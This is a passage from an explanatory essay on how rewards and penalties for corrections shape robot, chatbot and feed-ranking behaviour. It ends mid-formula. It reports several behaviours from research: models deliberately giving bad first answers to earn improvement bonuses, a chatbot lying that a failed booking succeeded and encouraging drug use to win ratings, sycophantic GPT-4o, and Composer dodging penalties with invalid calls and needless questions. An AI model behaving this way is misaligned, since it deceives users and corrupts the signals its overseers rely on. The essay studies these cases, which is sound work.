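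Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The first learns only from the reward for completing the task. The second guides the robot's choices. It adds the bonus to the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the first critic, so the person's corrective action gets the full 0.5 bonus and the robot's mistake just before it gets none.

RLIF subtracts a point when a person takes over and Q-OIL adds a bonus, but the two designs are compatible in principle because RLIF scores the robot's last action before the person steps in, while Q-OIL scores the person's actions afterwards.

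To test whether the agent needed two critics, Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation. With one critic, the success rate fell as the bonus grew, but with two it stayed about the same. In a simpler test on a 20-by-20 grid, a single critic spread the bonus over every place the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal.

Of the robot studies, this one comes closest to an experiment on rewarding corrections, because the researchers set the size of the bonus themselves and a larger bonus did more harm. If the supervisor steps in when progress stalls, getting stuck is a good way to collect the bonus. But inflated value estimates can also make an agent fail without drawing it towards takeovers, and success rates alone don't distinguish the two explanations. The study lacks a count of takeovers at each bonus size, which would help separate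 them.

With two critics, rewarding takeovers didn't make them more common. In tests on a real two-armed robot, a person took over 17 times while Q-OIL learned to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, and 36 times with a comparison method that gave no bonus for takeovers. Q-OIL then completed the task in half of its attempts, while the other method never did. Q-OIL may have needed less help because it learned faster. RLIF, which discourages takeovers most directly by penalising them, didn't learn within the allotted training time when people supervised simulated robots.

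## Can training on criticism make a language model err more?

Q-OIL's simulated robots did worse when a bonus for the correction was credited back to the mistake before it. Some language models were trained under a similar rule, which rewarded them for improving after criticism and counted that reward towards the first answer too. They learned to give bad first answers that they could then fix. A penalty can also increase errors when the model gives only one answer, because of how the training algorithm turns scores into changes in probability.

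### A bonus for improving

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a mathematics problem, read a standard note that its solution might contain an error, and answer again. The note was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong. Before training, the note lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% on first answers to 41.4% on second answers. When the researchers rewarded right second answers, the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it. Repeating a right answer received the same reward as correcting a wrong one, so the model never learned to correct its mistakes.

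The researchers therefore added a bonus for improvement. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. If one total scored the whole exchange, it would be

total = r₁ + r₂ + a(r₂ − r₁)

where a is the size of the bonus. Two right answers score 2, and a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 1 + a. Once a exceeds 1, the mistake leads to the higher total. At a = 10, the value Kumar and colleagues used, it scores 11.

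A wrong first answer is worthwhile only if the model is likely enough to fix it. At a = 10, it needs about an 18% chance of being corrected to earn as much reward, on average, as two right answers. The trained model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers to mathematics problems, so ordinary mistakes would not have been worth making. A deliberate mistake on a problem the model could already solve would be much easier to fix.

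Their method, SCoRe, avoids the problem by giving each answer credit only for its own reward instead of that total. The bonus belongs to the second answer, so a right first answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, however large the bonus is. First-answer accuracy in mathematics rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, and it was also 60.0% when the researchers left out the bonus. On a coding test, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems in 164.

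In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) later ran SCoRe on two other models, again with a = 10. Average first-answer accuracy across nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for one model and from 27.0% to 32.9% for the other.

Kumar and colleagues also tried letting later rewards count toward the first answer, with a discount factor of 0.8 and a = 1, and the model went back to repeating its first answer. With these settings, the first answer gets a credit of 1.8 when both answers are right and 1.6 when the model makes a mistake and then fixes it. At that discount, a would have to exceed 1.25 for a fixed mistake to get more credit than two right answers.

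### Planted errors

The clearest case comes from *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which a model is given a picture of a chart and writes a program to redraw it. The model then receives the chart its program drew, or an error message if the program failed, and tries again. In one set of experiments, the reward for the whole exchange was the second program's score, plus 0.1 if that score was higher than the first program's.

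The share of first programs that ran was 91.8% without the bonus and 64.5% with it. Tang and colleagues write that the model trained with the bonus was "intentionally producing extremely poor first-turn outputs". It could still write programs that ran, as 96.0% of its second attempts did. The share of charts that improved between attempts rose from 3.4% to 87.5%, so the training would have looked very successful to anyone who measured only improvement.

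The bonus was small, but nothing offset it because the first program's quality earned no reward. When the researchers also rewarded the first program, at half the weight of the second, 96.5% of first programs ran. Even then, the best strategy under the formula would be to put a tiny flaw in the first program, since lowering its score by 0.01 loses only 0.005 of reward and can gain 0.1. The model didn't find that strategy. It repeated its first program in 55.6% of cases and improved only 2.2% of the charts.

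*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and can correct itself within a single response. When training rewarded only a right final answer, accuracy was almost the same before and after the correction. When training also rewarded self-correction, the model sometimes reasoned its way to the right answer, gave a wrong one, and then made a trivial correction. Giving a wrong answer after reasoning correctly is good evidence that the model made these errors in order to correct them. This behavior also made training unstable and the model's reasoning worse overall.

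Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, saw the same problem in models with about a billion weights. Their reward for the whole exchange was

total = (r₂ − r₁) + g × r₁

where r₁ and r₂ are now the shares of tests that each program passes. At g = 0, training often drove the first score down, because only the difference counted. They settled on g = 0.5, although a failed program followed by a perfect one still scores 1 at that setting and two perfect programs score 0.5.

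At g = 0.5, the main model's first programs were right 45.0% of the time, up from 9.0% before reinforcement learning. The 9.0% is a poor baseline, because the original model solved 43.8% of the problems when its prompt included three worked examples. A version trained only on its second attempts reached 46.4%. So first-attempt accuracy didn't collapse, but the reward may not have improved it much.

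The two settings probably give different results because small models mostly repeat their first program. If the second program is a copy of the first, the total is g × r₁, so better programs raise it at g = 0.5 but not at g = 0. The incentive to plant errors only matters once a model can write two programs of different quality.

Some planted errors could still have gone unnoticed. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, the first program had the right logic but the wrong function name, and the second changed the name. The wrong name would look the same whether it was accidental or planted.

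While developing their own training method, Abbasloo and Cheng also saw models degrade their first answers. In this method, the model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges that argument, and answers again. It receives a reward of 1 for a right first answer, 0.4 for a right judgment and 1 for a right final answer. The reward for the final answer doubles if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong. The researchers mention the degraded first answers in an appendix, without figures or the settings that produced them. At the published settings, a deliberately wrong first answer can at best lead to the same total reward as two right answers, and first answers improved in both models they trained.

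The credit that reaches the first answer under each rule, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, is:

| Rule | Right, then right | Wrong, then right | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, separate credit | 1 | 0 | Not reported |
| Kumar and colleagues, credit flows back | 1.8 | 1.6 | Not reported |
| Tang and colleagues, bonus alone | 1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues, first program also rewarded | 1.5 | 1.1 | Mostly gone |
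| Cho and colleagues, g = 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Cho and colleagues, g = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Not reported |
| Abbasloo and Cheng | 2.4 | 1.4 or 2.4 | Yes, at unknown settings |

In these experiments the model got a chance to revise after every first answer, good or bad. A planted error left more room for improvement in the revision, but it didn't make criticism more likely. The reinforcer was the bonus, and the request to try again gave the model a chance to earn it.

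Abbasloo and Cheng's method also had a different kind of drawback. It made models less likely to fix a real mistake when a user pointed it out. When a model was wrong and the challenger was right, the model ended on the right answer 84.1% of the time before training and 53.3% afterwards. When the model was right and the challenger was wrong, it ended on the right answer more often after training, up from 53.3% to 88.9%. Overall, accuracy after a challenge rose from 63.5% to 75.8%.

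### Second chances without a bonus

Other methods let a model retry after criticism but don't reward the improvement itself. Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2025), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, trained models on tasks such as writing a sentence of exactly six words. A program checked each of up to four attempts and reported any errors to the model. The reward was the best score among the attempts, so an early error didn't change the reward if a later attempt succeeded.

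When Bezalel and colleagues trained two models on several tasks at once, one did worse on early attempts than a baseline trained without feedback, and the other about matched it. Both overtook the baseline on later attempts. Bezalel and colleagues attributed this to the baseline being greedier. A model that can always try again has less to gain from getting it right the first time, so its first attempts may be worse even without planted errors.

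Allowing retries without a penalty doesn't always make a model err more. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that received the same reward whichever attempt succeeded. It slightly outperformed a model trained on single attempts, even when both had only one try.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a large model critiques a smaller model's answer and the smaller model tries again. The ordinary version of this training adds up the rewards from all attempts, but the exchange normally ends once an answer is right, so a correct first answer and a corrected mistake both receive a total reward of 1. On logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, the smaller model solved 5.8% on the first attempt before training, 35.2% after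 training with critiques, and 37.3% after training without them. The critiques made similarly little difference on most other tasks, though on one puzzle they raised first-attempt accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0%.

The critiques helped much more when Song and colleagues used them to train the first answer directly. One method trains the model to produce, from the question alone, the kind of answer it gave after reading the critique. This raised the score on knights and knaves puzzles to 80.2%. Another method, which trains the model to predict the critique itself, raised the score to 88.0%. Neither method gives extra reward for a wrong first answer.

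The most cautious approach is to give the first answer no reward. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) asked a model that had failed a task to write a short note on what went wrong and then try again. If the second attempt succeeded, the algorithm rewarded only the words of the note. First-attempt accuracy still rose in every model they trained, in one case from 6.0% to 34.9% on arithmetic puzzles. Bensal and colleagues think learning to write better notes helped the models reason in general.

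Tang and colleagues did something similar in the first stage of their final method. They sampled one initial program for each chart, had the model write several revisions of it, and trained only on the revisions. *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves a random number of early steps out of the update, so that training doesn't reinforce errors made before a successful correction.

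### Penalties that raise the wrong answer

Penalising single answers can also teach a model to err. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities. Both probabilities can fall while the gap widens, which makes another answer more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). In their simplest example, they trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

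Suppose customers ask the repair chatbot whether they can leave the water on while they change a tap. The developers find "Never" too abrupt and train the model to prefer "No". Suppose also that the model stores how affirmative each word is as a single value: +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". It multiplies this value by an internal number h, and the probability of each word is proportional to e raised to the result. The gap between the scores of "No" and "Never" is then exactly h, so training raises h:

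| h | Yes | No | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5% | 26.8% | 72.7% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| +1 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

At h = +1, "No" is more probable than "Never", as the developers wanted, but nearly every customer gets advice to leave the water on. Real models have thousands of internal numbers instead of one, which gives training more ways to separate two words. But Razin and colleagues found that displacement is worst when the two answers have similar internal representations, as "No" and "Never" do here. When they trained one model to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

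An answer's length can distort its penalty too. GRPO, which scores each answer against the others in its group, originally divided an answer's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones. When they removed the division, wrong answers became shorter.

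Suppose a model gives a right answer of 1,000 tokens 20% of the time, a short wrong answer of 100 tokens 40% of the time, and a long wrong answer of 1,000 tokens the other 40%. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.2 and both wrong answers have an advantage of −0.2. If each kind of answer is a single choice with its own adjustable score, and training divides each answer's advantage by its length, the first update makes the short wrong answer rarer. About 60% of the probability it loses goes to the long wrong answer and the rest to the right one. Without the division by length, both wrong answers become rarer.

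In this example, the long wrong answer scores below average but still becomes more frequent because the short one is penalised more heavily. Without its own penalty, the long answer would gain even more. If the developers kept the credit for right answers and dropped all penalties for wrong ones, the long wrong answer would become rarer. By Skinner's test, the practice of penalising wrong answers therefore reinforces long wrong ones.

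Likelihood displacement fits the definition less well. Training penalises "Never", which does become rarer, but "Yes", which nobody scored, becomes more likely. This counts as a correction that backfired only if the behaviour being corrected is broader than the use of a single word, such as giving customers dangerous advice or complying with unsafe requests.

Neither effect depends on an overseer's attention. The scores could come from a file compiled a year earlier, with nobody responding to the model while it trains, so there would be no attention to withhold through planned ignoring. The remedy is to change the formula or the choice of pairs.

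### When penalties alone work

Despite these failures, penalties can improve a model, as Zhu and colleagues showed by training with penalties alone. When they instead rewarded only right answers, the model became more likely to solve a problem in one try but less likely to solve it when given many tries, because its answers became less varied.

Displacement happens in this kind of training as well, but it can correct itself. Suppose a model gives wrong answer A 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and wrong answer B 20% of the time. Penalties reduce A to 20%, and the other two answers split the difference in proportion to their original shares. The right answer rises to 48% and B rises to 32%, although wrong answers overall fall from 70% to 52%. Since the model keeps producing fresh answers during training, B soon turns up, and the algorithm penalises it too.

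Preference training often uses a fixed set of pairs instead. If "Yes" appears in none of them, training never penalizes it, however often the model comes to produce it. This probably explains much of why penalties worked so well for Zhu and colleagues and so badly in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, though the two studies also used different tasks and algorithms.

### Criticism as a condition

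Developers can also train on criticism without turning it into a score. They collect answers and people's comments on them, then train the model to reproduce each answer from the question and the comment. Afterwards, they give the model a question with a favourable comment, and it writes an answer to match. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, call such a model a feedback-conditional policy. Song and colleagues describe the feedback in these methods as a goal in hindsight, whereas their own critiques are a step in a conversation.

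By Bayes' rule, the trained model should approximate

P(answer | question, comment) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

Suppose the repair chatbot leaves out the valve in 30% of its answers. Users write "clear and complete" after 60% of the complete answers and 5% of the incomplete ones. When conditioned on that comment, the model should leave out the valve only about 3.4% of the time. Suppose users also write "you forgot the valve" after 80% of the incomplete answers and, by mistake, after 1% of the complete ones. When conditioned on this criticism, the model should leave out the valve about 97% of the time.

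Here, the complaint makes the omission more likely only when the model is conditioned on that complaint. The model learns which answers draw which comments, and the developers choose the comment to condition it on. Because this training does not maximize a return, neither a later correction nor a bonus for improvement can reward the omission.

Luo, Liu and colleagues add a second stage, in which the model generates answers conditioned on favourable comments, gets new feedback on those answers, and trains on the results. On mathematics and general reasoning problems, this did about as well as GRPO. But the method depends on accurate comments. If users praise short answers because they haven't noticed that the valve is missing, a model asked for a praiseworthy answer will leave the valve out.

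## What do chatbots learn from users' ratings, complaints and continued conversation?

A company that runs a chatbot can learn from its users by collecting ratings, interpreting what they write after an answer, or measuring how long they keep talking and how often they come back. A complaint made through a rating counts as a penalty, while the effect of a written complaint depends on how a program interprets it. If the company only counts messages or visits, a complaint can register the same way as a compliment.

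### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on the ratings of simulated users. A second language model played the user and judged how satisfied that user would be. The researchers labelled the best conversations thumbs-up and the worst thumbs-down, trained the chatbot towards the former and away from the latter, and repeated the process with conversations from the updated chatbot. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

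- A user in a therapy-like chat wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use.
- A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot can see the error.
- A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that gives away their own opinion.

The chatbot had been through safety training and behaved well almost everywhere at first. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and agreeing with extreme political views. In the booking task, users tended to give the chatbot a thumbs-down when it mentioned the error, and it learned to say that the booking had gone through. The thumbs-down worked as a punisher, but the chatbot couldn't repair the booking tool, so the ratings could only change whether it admitted the failure.

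Most people would probably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy task in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints about their character, and gave everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they were 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some tasks. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York.

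No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues call their setup for the advice task unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot had little chance to learn to make a mistake and then get a thumbs-up for fixing it. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable.

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

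The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company didn't report retraining the model without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

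Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in the reward, so it was a poor test of whether those ratings were misleading.

Both cases show models learning to win approval rather than provoke reprimands, as expected when a thumbs-down lowered the reward. OpenAI lists "fueling anger" among the update's faults, but this presumably means siding with people who were already angry about something, rather than making them angry at the chatbot.

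### Hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used only positive feedback from users, the heart that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more of them than the version without that reward, or about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100.

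This version was more cheerful, but it scored lower on the helpfulness reward model and said goodbye too often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In some conversations, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

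In this scheme, an answer that enrages the user gets a zero, even if the user complains, and so does one that the user reads without reacting. Nearly every message gets a zero, so the penalty for annoying people is very small. But the chatbot gains nothing by annoying them either, and in this case it learned to end conversations rather than prolong them.

### What people write next

Written corrections are far more common than praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again with feedback or clarification in 26.51% of their messages and expressed praise or satisfaction in 1.25%. After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of users' messages.

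Jin and colleagues used these corrections to train a model. If the repair chatbot leaves out the valve and the user points this out, the model rewrites its answer using the feedback. Training then teaches it to prefer the rewrite to its first answer as a reply to the original question. Training therefore discourages the omission, which it might not do if the whole conversation received a single reward.

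The researchers also tested this on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed out where a solution went wrong but didn't correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't need a rewrite. They show the model the user's next message and compute how much less, or more, likely each word of its original answer would then have been:

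advantage of a word = ln[P(word | question, next message) / P(word | question)]

Suppose the repair chatbot skips the valve and begins its instructions with "Unscrew", a word it had given a probability of 0.6. If that probability falls to 0.2 when the model also sees the complaint, the advantage is ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.10, and training makes "Unscrew" less likely at that point. If the user's next message is about the weather, the probability should hardly change, so the advantage stays near zero.

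Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learner treats a scolding in a similar way, as information about what the teacher wanted. After training on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations, a model with eight billion weights improved on every test the researchers reported. A model with four billion weights got better at following instructions, but its score on a test of hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

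### Complaints that mislead

Both methods learn as readily from unjustified complaints as from justified ones. For example, people complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on users' next messages and used another model to look for complaints about justified refusals. This second model found and corrected about 572 such examples in a dataset of 186,000. Without these corrections, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so it had evidently learned to penalize refusals in general.

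Praise can also be misleading. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that users often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused.

Questions are harder to classify than complaints. Peng and colleagues score an answer from 1 to 4 by what the user writes next. Outright rejection scores 1, a correction 2, engagement such as a relevant follow-up question 3, and clear satisfaction 4. Liu and colleagues instead count a request for missing information as negative feedback. Suppose the repair chatbot doesn't mention the valve and the user politely asks, "Should I turn the water off first?" The question may count as engagement under the first scheme and as negative feedback under the second.

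Under Peng and colleagues' scheme, the omission could then get a 3. A complete answer might get no score, because the user would move on to another topic and the researchers drop such cases as neutral. A mild correction could plausibly act as a reward in this way, though this may be rare in practice. The classifier was instructed to choose "neutral" when in doubt, and the finished reward model did well on tests of whether it prefers correct answers. But those tests didn't include omissions that prompt polite questions.

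According to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), implicit feedback is generally hard to interpret because some answers are more likely than others to draw any reaction, and the lack of one doesn't necessarily mean that a user was dissatisfied. For instance, someone may like an answer and still not copy it.

Researchers disagree about whether written feedback is too noisy to be useful. Liu and colleagues trained two small models to favour answers that users praised over answers they complained about, with mixed results. On a benchmark of difficult real requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3. They also trained the models on a stronger model's rewrites of the criticised answers. When the rewrites took account of the complaint, the model whose score had fallen did better on short, simple questions but again did worse on the difficult requests.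 Training it on rewrites that ignored the complaint improved both scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess users' unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but that automatic judges fail to detect its usefulness. They planted errors in good answers, sometimes by deleting a crucial detail, and asked two models to improve the answers with and without simulated feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. The smaller one fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without.

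Yet when a strong language model compared the larger model's revisions, it more often preferred those written without feedback. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, it chose that revision just 54.6% of the time. The figure for real conversations was 34%, but it is much less certain. People and the program agreed well on whether planted errors had been fixed (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on whether real ones had (0.24).

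A developer who used such a judge to choose training examples could reward the answer that still had the error instead of the one that the user's correction had improved.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also estimate that only 47.9% of real negative feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been good, so penalising it would make the model worse for users who aren't vegan.

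### A coding assistant that avoided penalties

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the users' code. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to personal agents, which learn from corrections and repeated requests as people use them.

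Dissatisfied messages fell, as one would expect if complaints work as penalties. But Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work.

Composer has to call tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. The developers originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Discarded examples earned no reward, so the invalid calls weren't reinforced directly. Instead, penalties for failed attempts presumably made valid calls on hard tasks less likely, which raised the probability of invalid ones. The developers stopped this behaviour by penalising invalid calls.

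Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, but the reward never made asking too much score worse than editing. Composer therefore edited less and less until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

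Behaviour analysts would class both habits as avoidance, a kind of negative reinforcement in which the behaviour prevents something unpleasant instead of ending it. Each clarifying question helped the model avoid a penalty, but it also invited another message from the user, so an observer might have mistaken it for attention-seeking.

Jackson and colleagues write as though Composer had worked out what it was doing, but they offer no evidence about its reasoning, and training could have produced both habits without any reasoning. Their account is also a company's description of its own product, and it doesn't give the number of broken calls. It is still the clearest case here of a model in public use that learned to escape correction. The model learned this because its developer treated corrections as penalties, which most developers would consider the safe choice.

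### When any reply counts

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with invented characters for fun. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking. In its simplest version, a message counted as engaging if the user replied at all. The chatbot generated four candidate replies for each turn, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

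If the makers of the repair chatbot adopted this label, an answer without the valve would fare very differently than under the other signals:

| What the user does | Thumbs rating | Peng and colleagues' score | "Any reply" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-down and leaves | Penalty | None | Failure |
| Writes "This is useless" | None | Probably 1 | Success |
| Writes "You forgot the valve" | None | 2 | Success |
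| Asks "Should I turn the water off first?" | None | 3, or none if judged neutral | Success |
| Works it out alone and leaves | None | None | Failure |

Irvine and colleagues got longer conversations when they counted a chatbot's reply as a success only if the user sent at least two more messages, rather than one. Under that rule, a reply fails if the user complains once and leaves, but it still succeeds if the user complains and then argues.

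The app also has a button that asks for a different reply, which is a fairly clear sign of dissatisfaction. The researchers compared three reward models over 30 days with a chatbot that had none:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Change in conversation length | Change in use of the retry button | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
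| Not press retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Keep talking and not press retry | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Retries fell, even when the reward was for continued conversation alone. One would expect them to rise if the app had been choosing replies that annoyed people into answering, so most of the extra conversation was probably friendly, or at least willing. But that reward lengthened conversations the most and kept the fewest users, which suggests that some of the extra messages were worth little to the people who wrote them. The size of the retention gap is uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. All three versions also count a user who types an insult without pressing the button as satisfied.

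The chatbot's weights didn't change in these experiments, so it learned nothing from the replies. The reward model did learn from them, and it could still make a type of message more common by choosing among the candidates.

### Twenty-three turns

Microsoft's XiaoIce, a companion chatbot launched in China in 2014, had a similar target, the average number of conversation turns per session. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that this average rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the fourth, and was still 23 in the sixth. In the company's own study, conversations between people averaged 9.

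Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could game the measure by repeatedly saying it doesn't understand and asking what the user means, which can make a conversation longer because the user has to explain. This is fairly close to rewarding a chatbot for an error because the error draws a correction. To address this, they averaged the measure over one to six months, reasoning that few people go back to a chatbot that bores them. They also added skills such as controlling household devices, which shorten conversations by getting things done.

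A high average turn count doesn't distinguish hostile turns from friendly ones, however. To illustrate how XiaoIce wins people over, Zhou and colleagues print a long conversation in which the user first calls it stupid, then shameless and a liar, and later says they are falling in love with it. Much of this reads like teasing, but the turn count would be the same if the insults were sincere. The developers could have told the difference, at least roughly, because XiaoIce had a component for detecting users' emotions and they had checked human conversations for swearing and bullying when they designed its personality. They didn't use either method to adjust the count.

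XiaoIce's developers also chose new features partly by this number, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm would adjust individual replies to increase it. The developers would have had many chances to reject a feature that kept people talking by irritating them.

Longer conversations are not always more satisfying. The team that built a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for conversational programs, compared conversation length with users' ratings in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020). Ratings rose with the number of turns up to a point and then fell. The team suggests that the chatbot ran out of fresh material, so the longest conversations included people who had grown tired of it.

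### Goodbyes and return visits

When a user is about to leave, a chatbot trained for engagement has one last chance to get another message. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how companion apps respond to goodbyes. In one study, a GPT model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye.

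A real user might answer such a message with affection, guilt or irritation, and counting replies wouldn't distinguish between these reactions. These 1,200 conversations can't show how a real user would react, because the user was a program and each conversation ended with the chatbot's reply. They also don't show that training on engagement produced the tactics. The tactics might instead come from a character written to be clingy, or from a model trained on many love stories.

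OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. The company also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better measure than minutes, but they also include people who come back because something has gone wrong, such as a flooded kitchen.

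Over longer periods, users who complain more seem more likely to stop using a chatbot. Han and colleagues compared how new Meta AI users behaved on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week. When the share of thumbs-down ratings was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 7% lower. When the share of hearts was ten points higher, the odds were 8% higher. These are only correlations, and people who dislike a chatbot may be more likely both to complain and to quit. But if the answers that provoke complaints do drive people away, training on return visits would discourage those answers. Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention as a signal, though they warn that such long-term outcomes are much harder to predict from a single response.

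## Do social media ranking systems count criticism as success?

Training a chatbot to get replies changes what it writes. Social media companies leave most of the writing to users but choose which posts each user sees, often partly by predicting which ones they will reply to. People also reply to say that a post is wrong, so a correction can bring the post more readers. Some platforms subtract points when users report a post or press "not interested", so an annoyed reader can help a post by replying to it or hurt it by reporting it.

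### How X ranks a feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its For You feed of recommended posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report, dates the release of the current weights to 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of that code, traces what happens when somebody opens the feed:

1. The system gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers.
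2. A neural network called Phoenix predicts how likely this person is to take each of about sixty actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the totals, for instance by multiplying the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, and selects 50 posts.
5. It removes any that break its visibility rules and shows 35.

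The sum in the third step is

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + w₃ × P(action 3) + …

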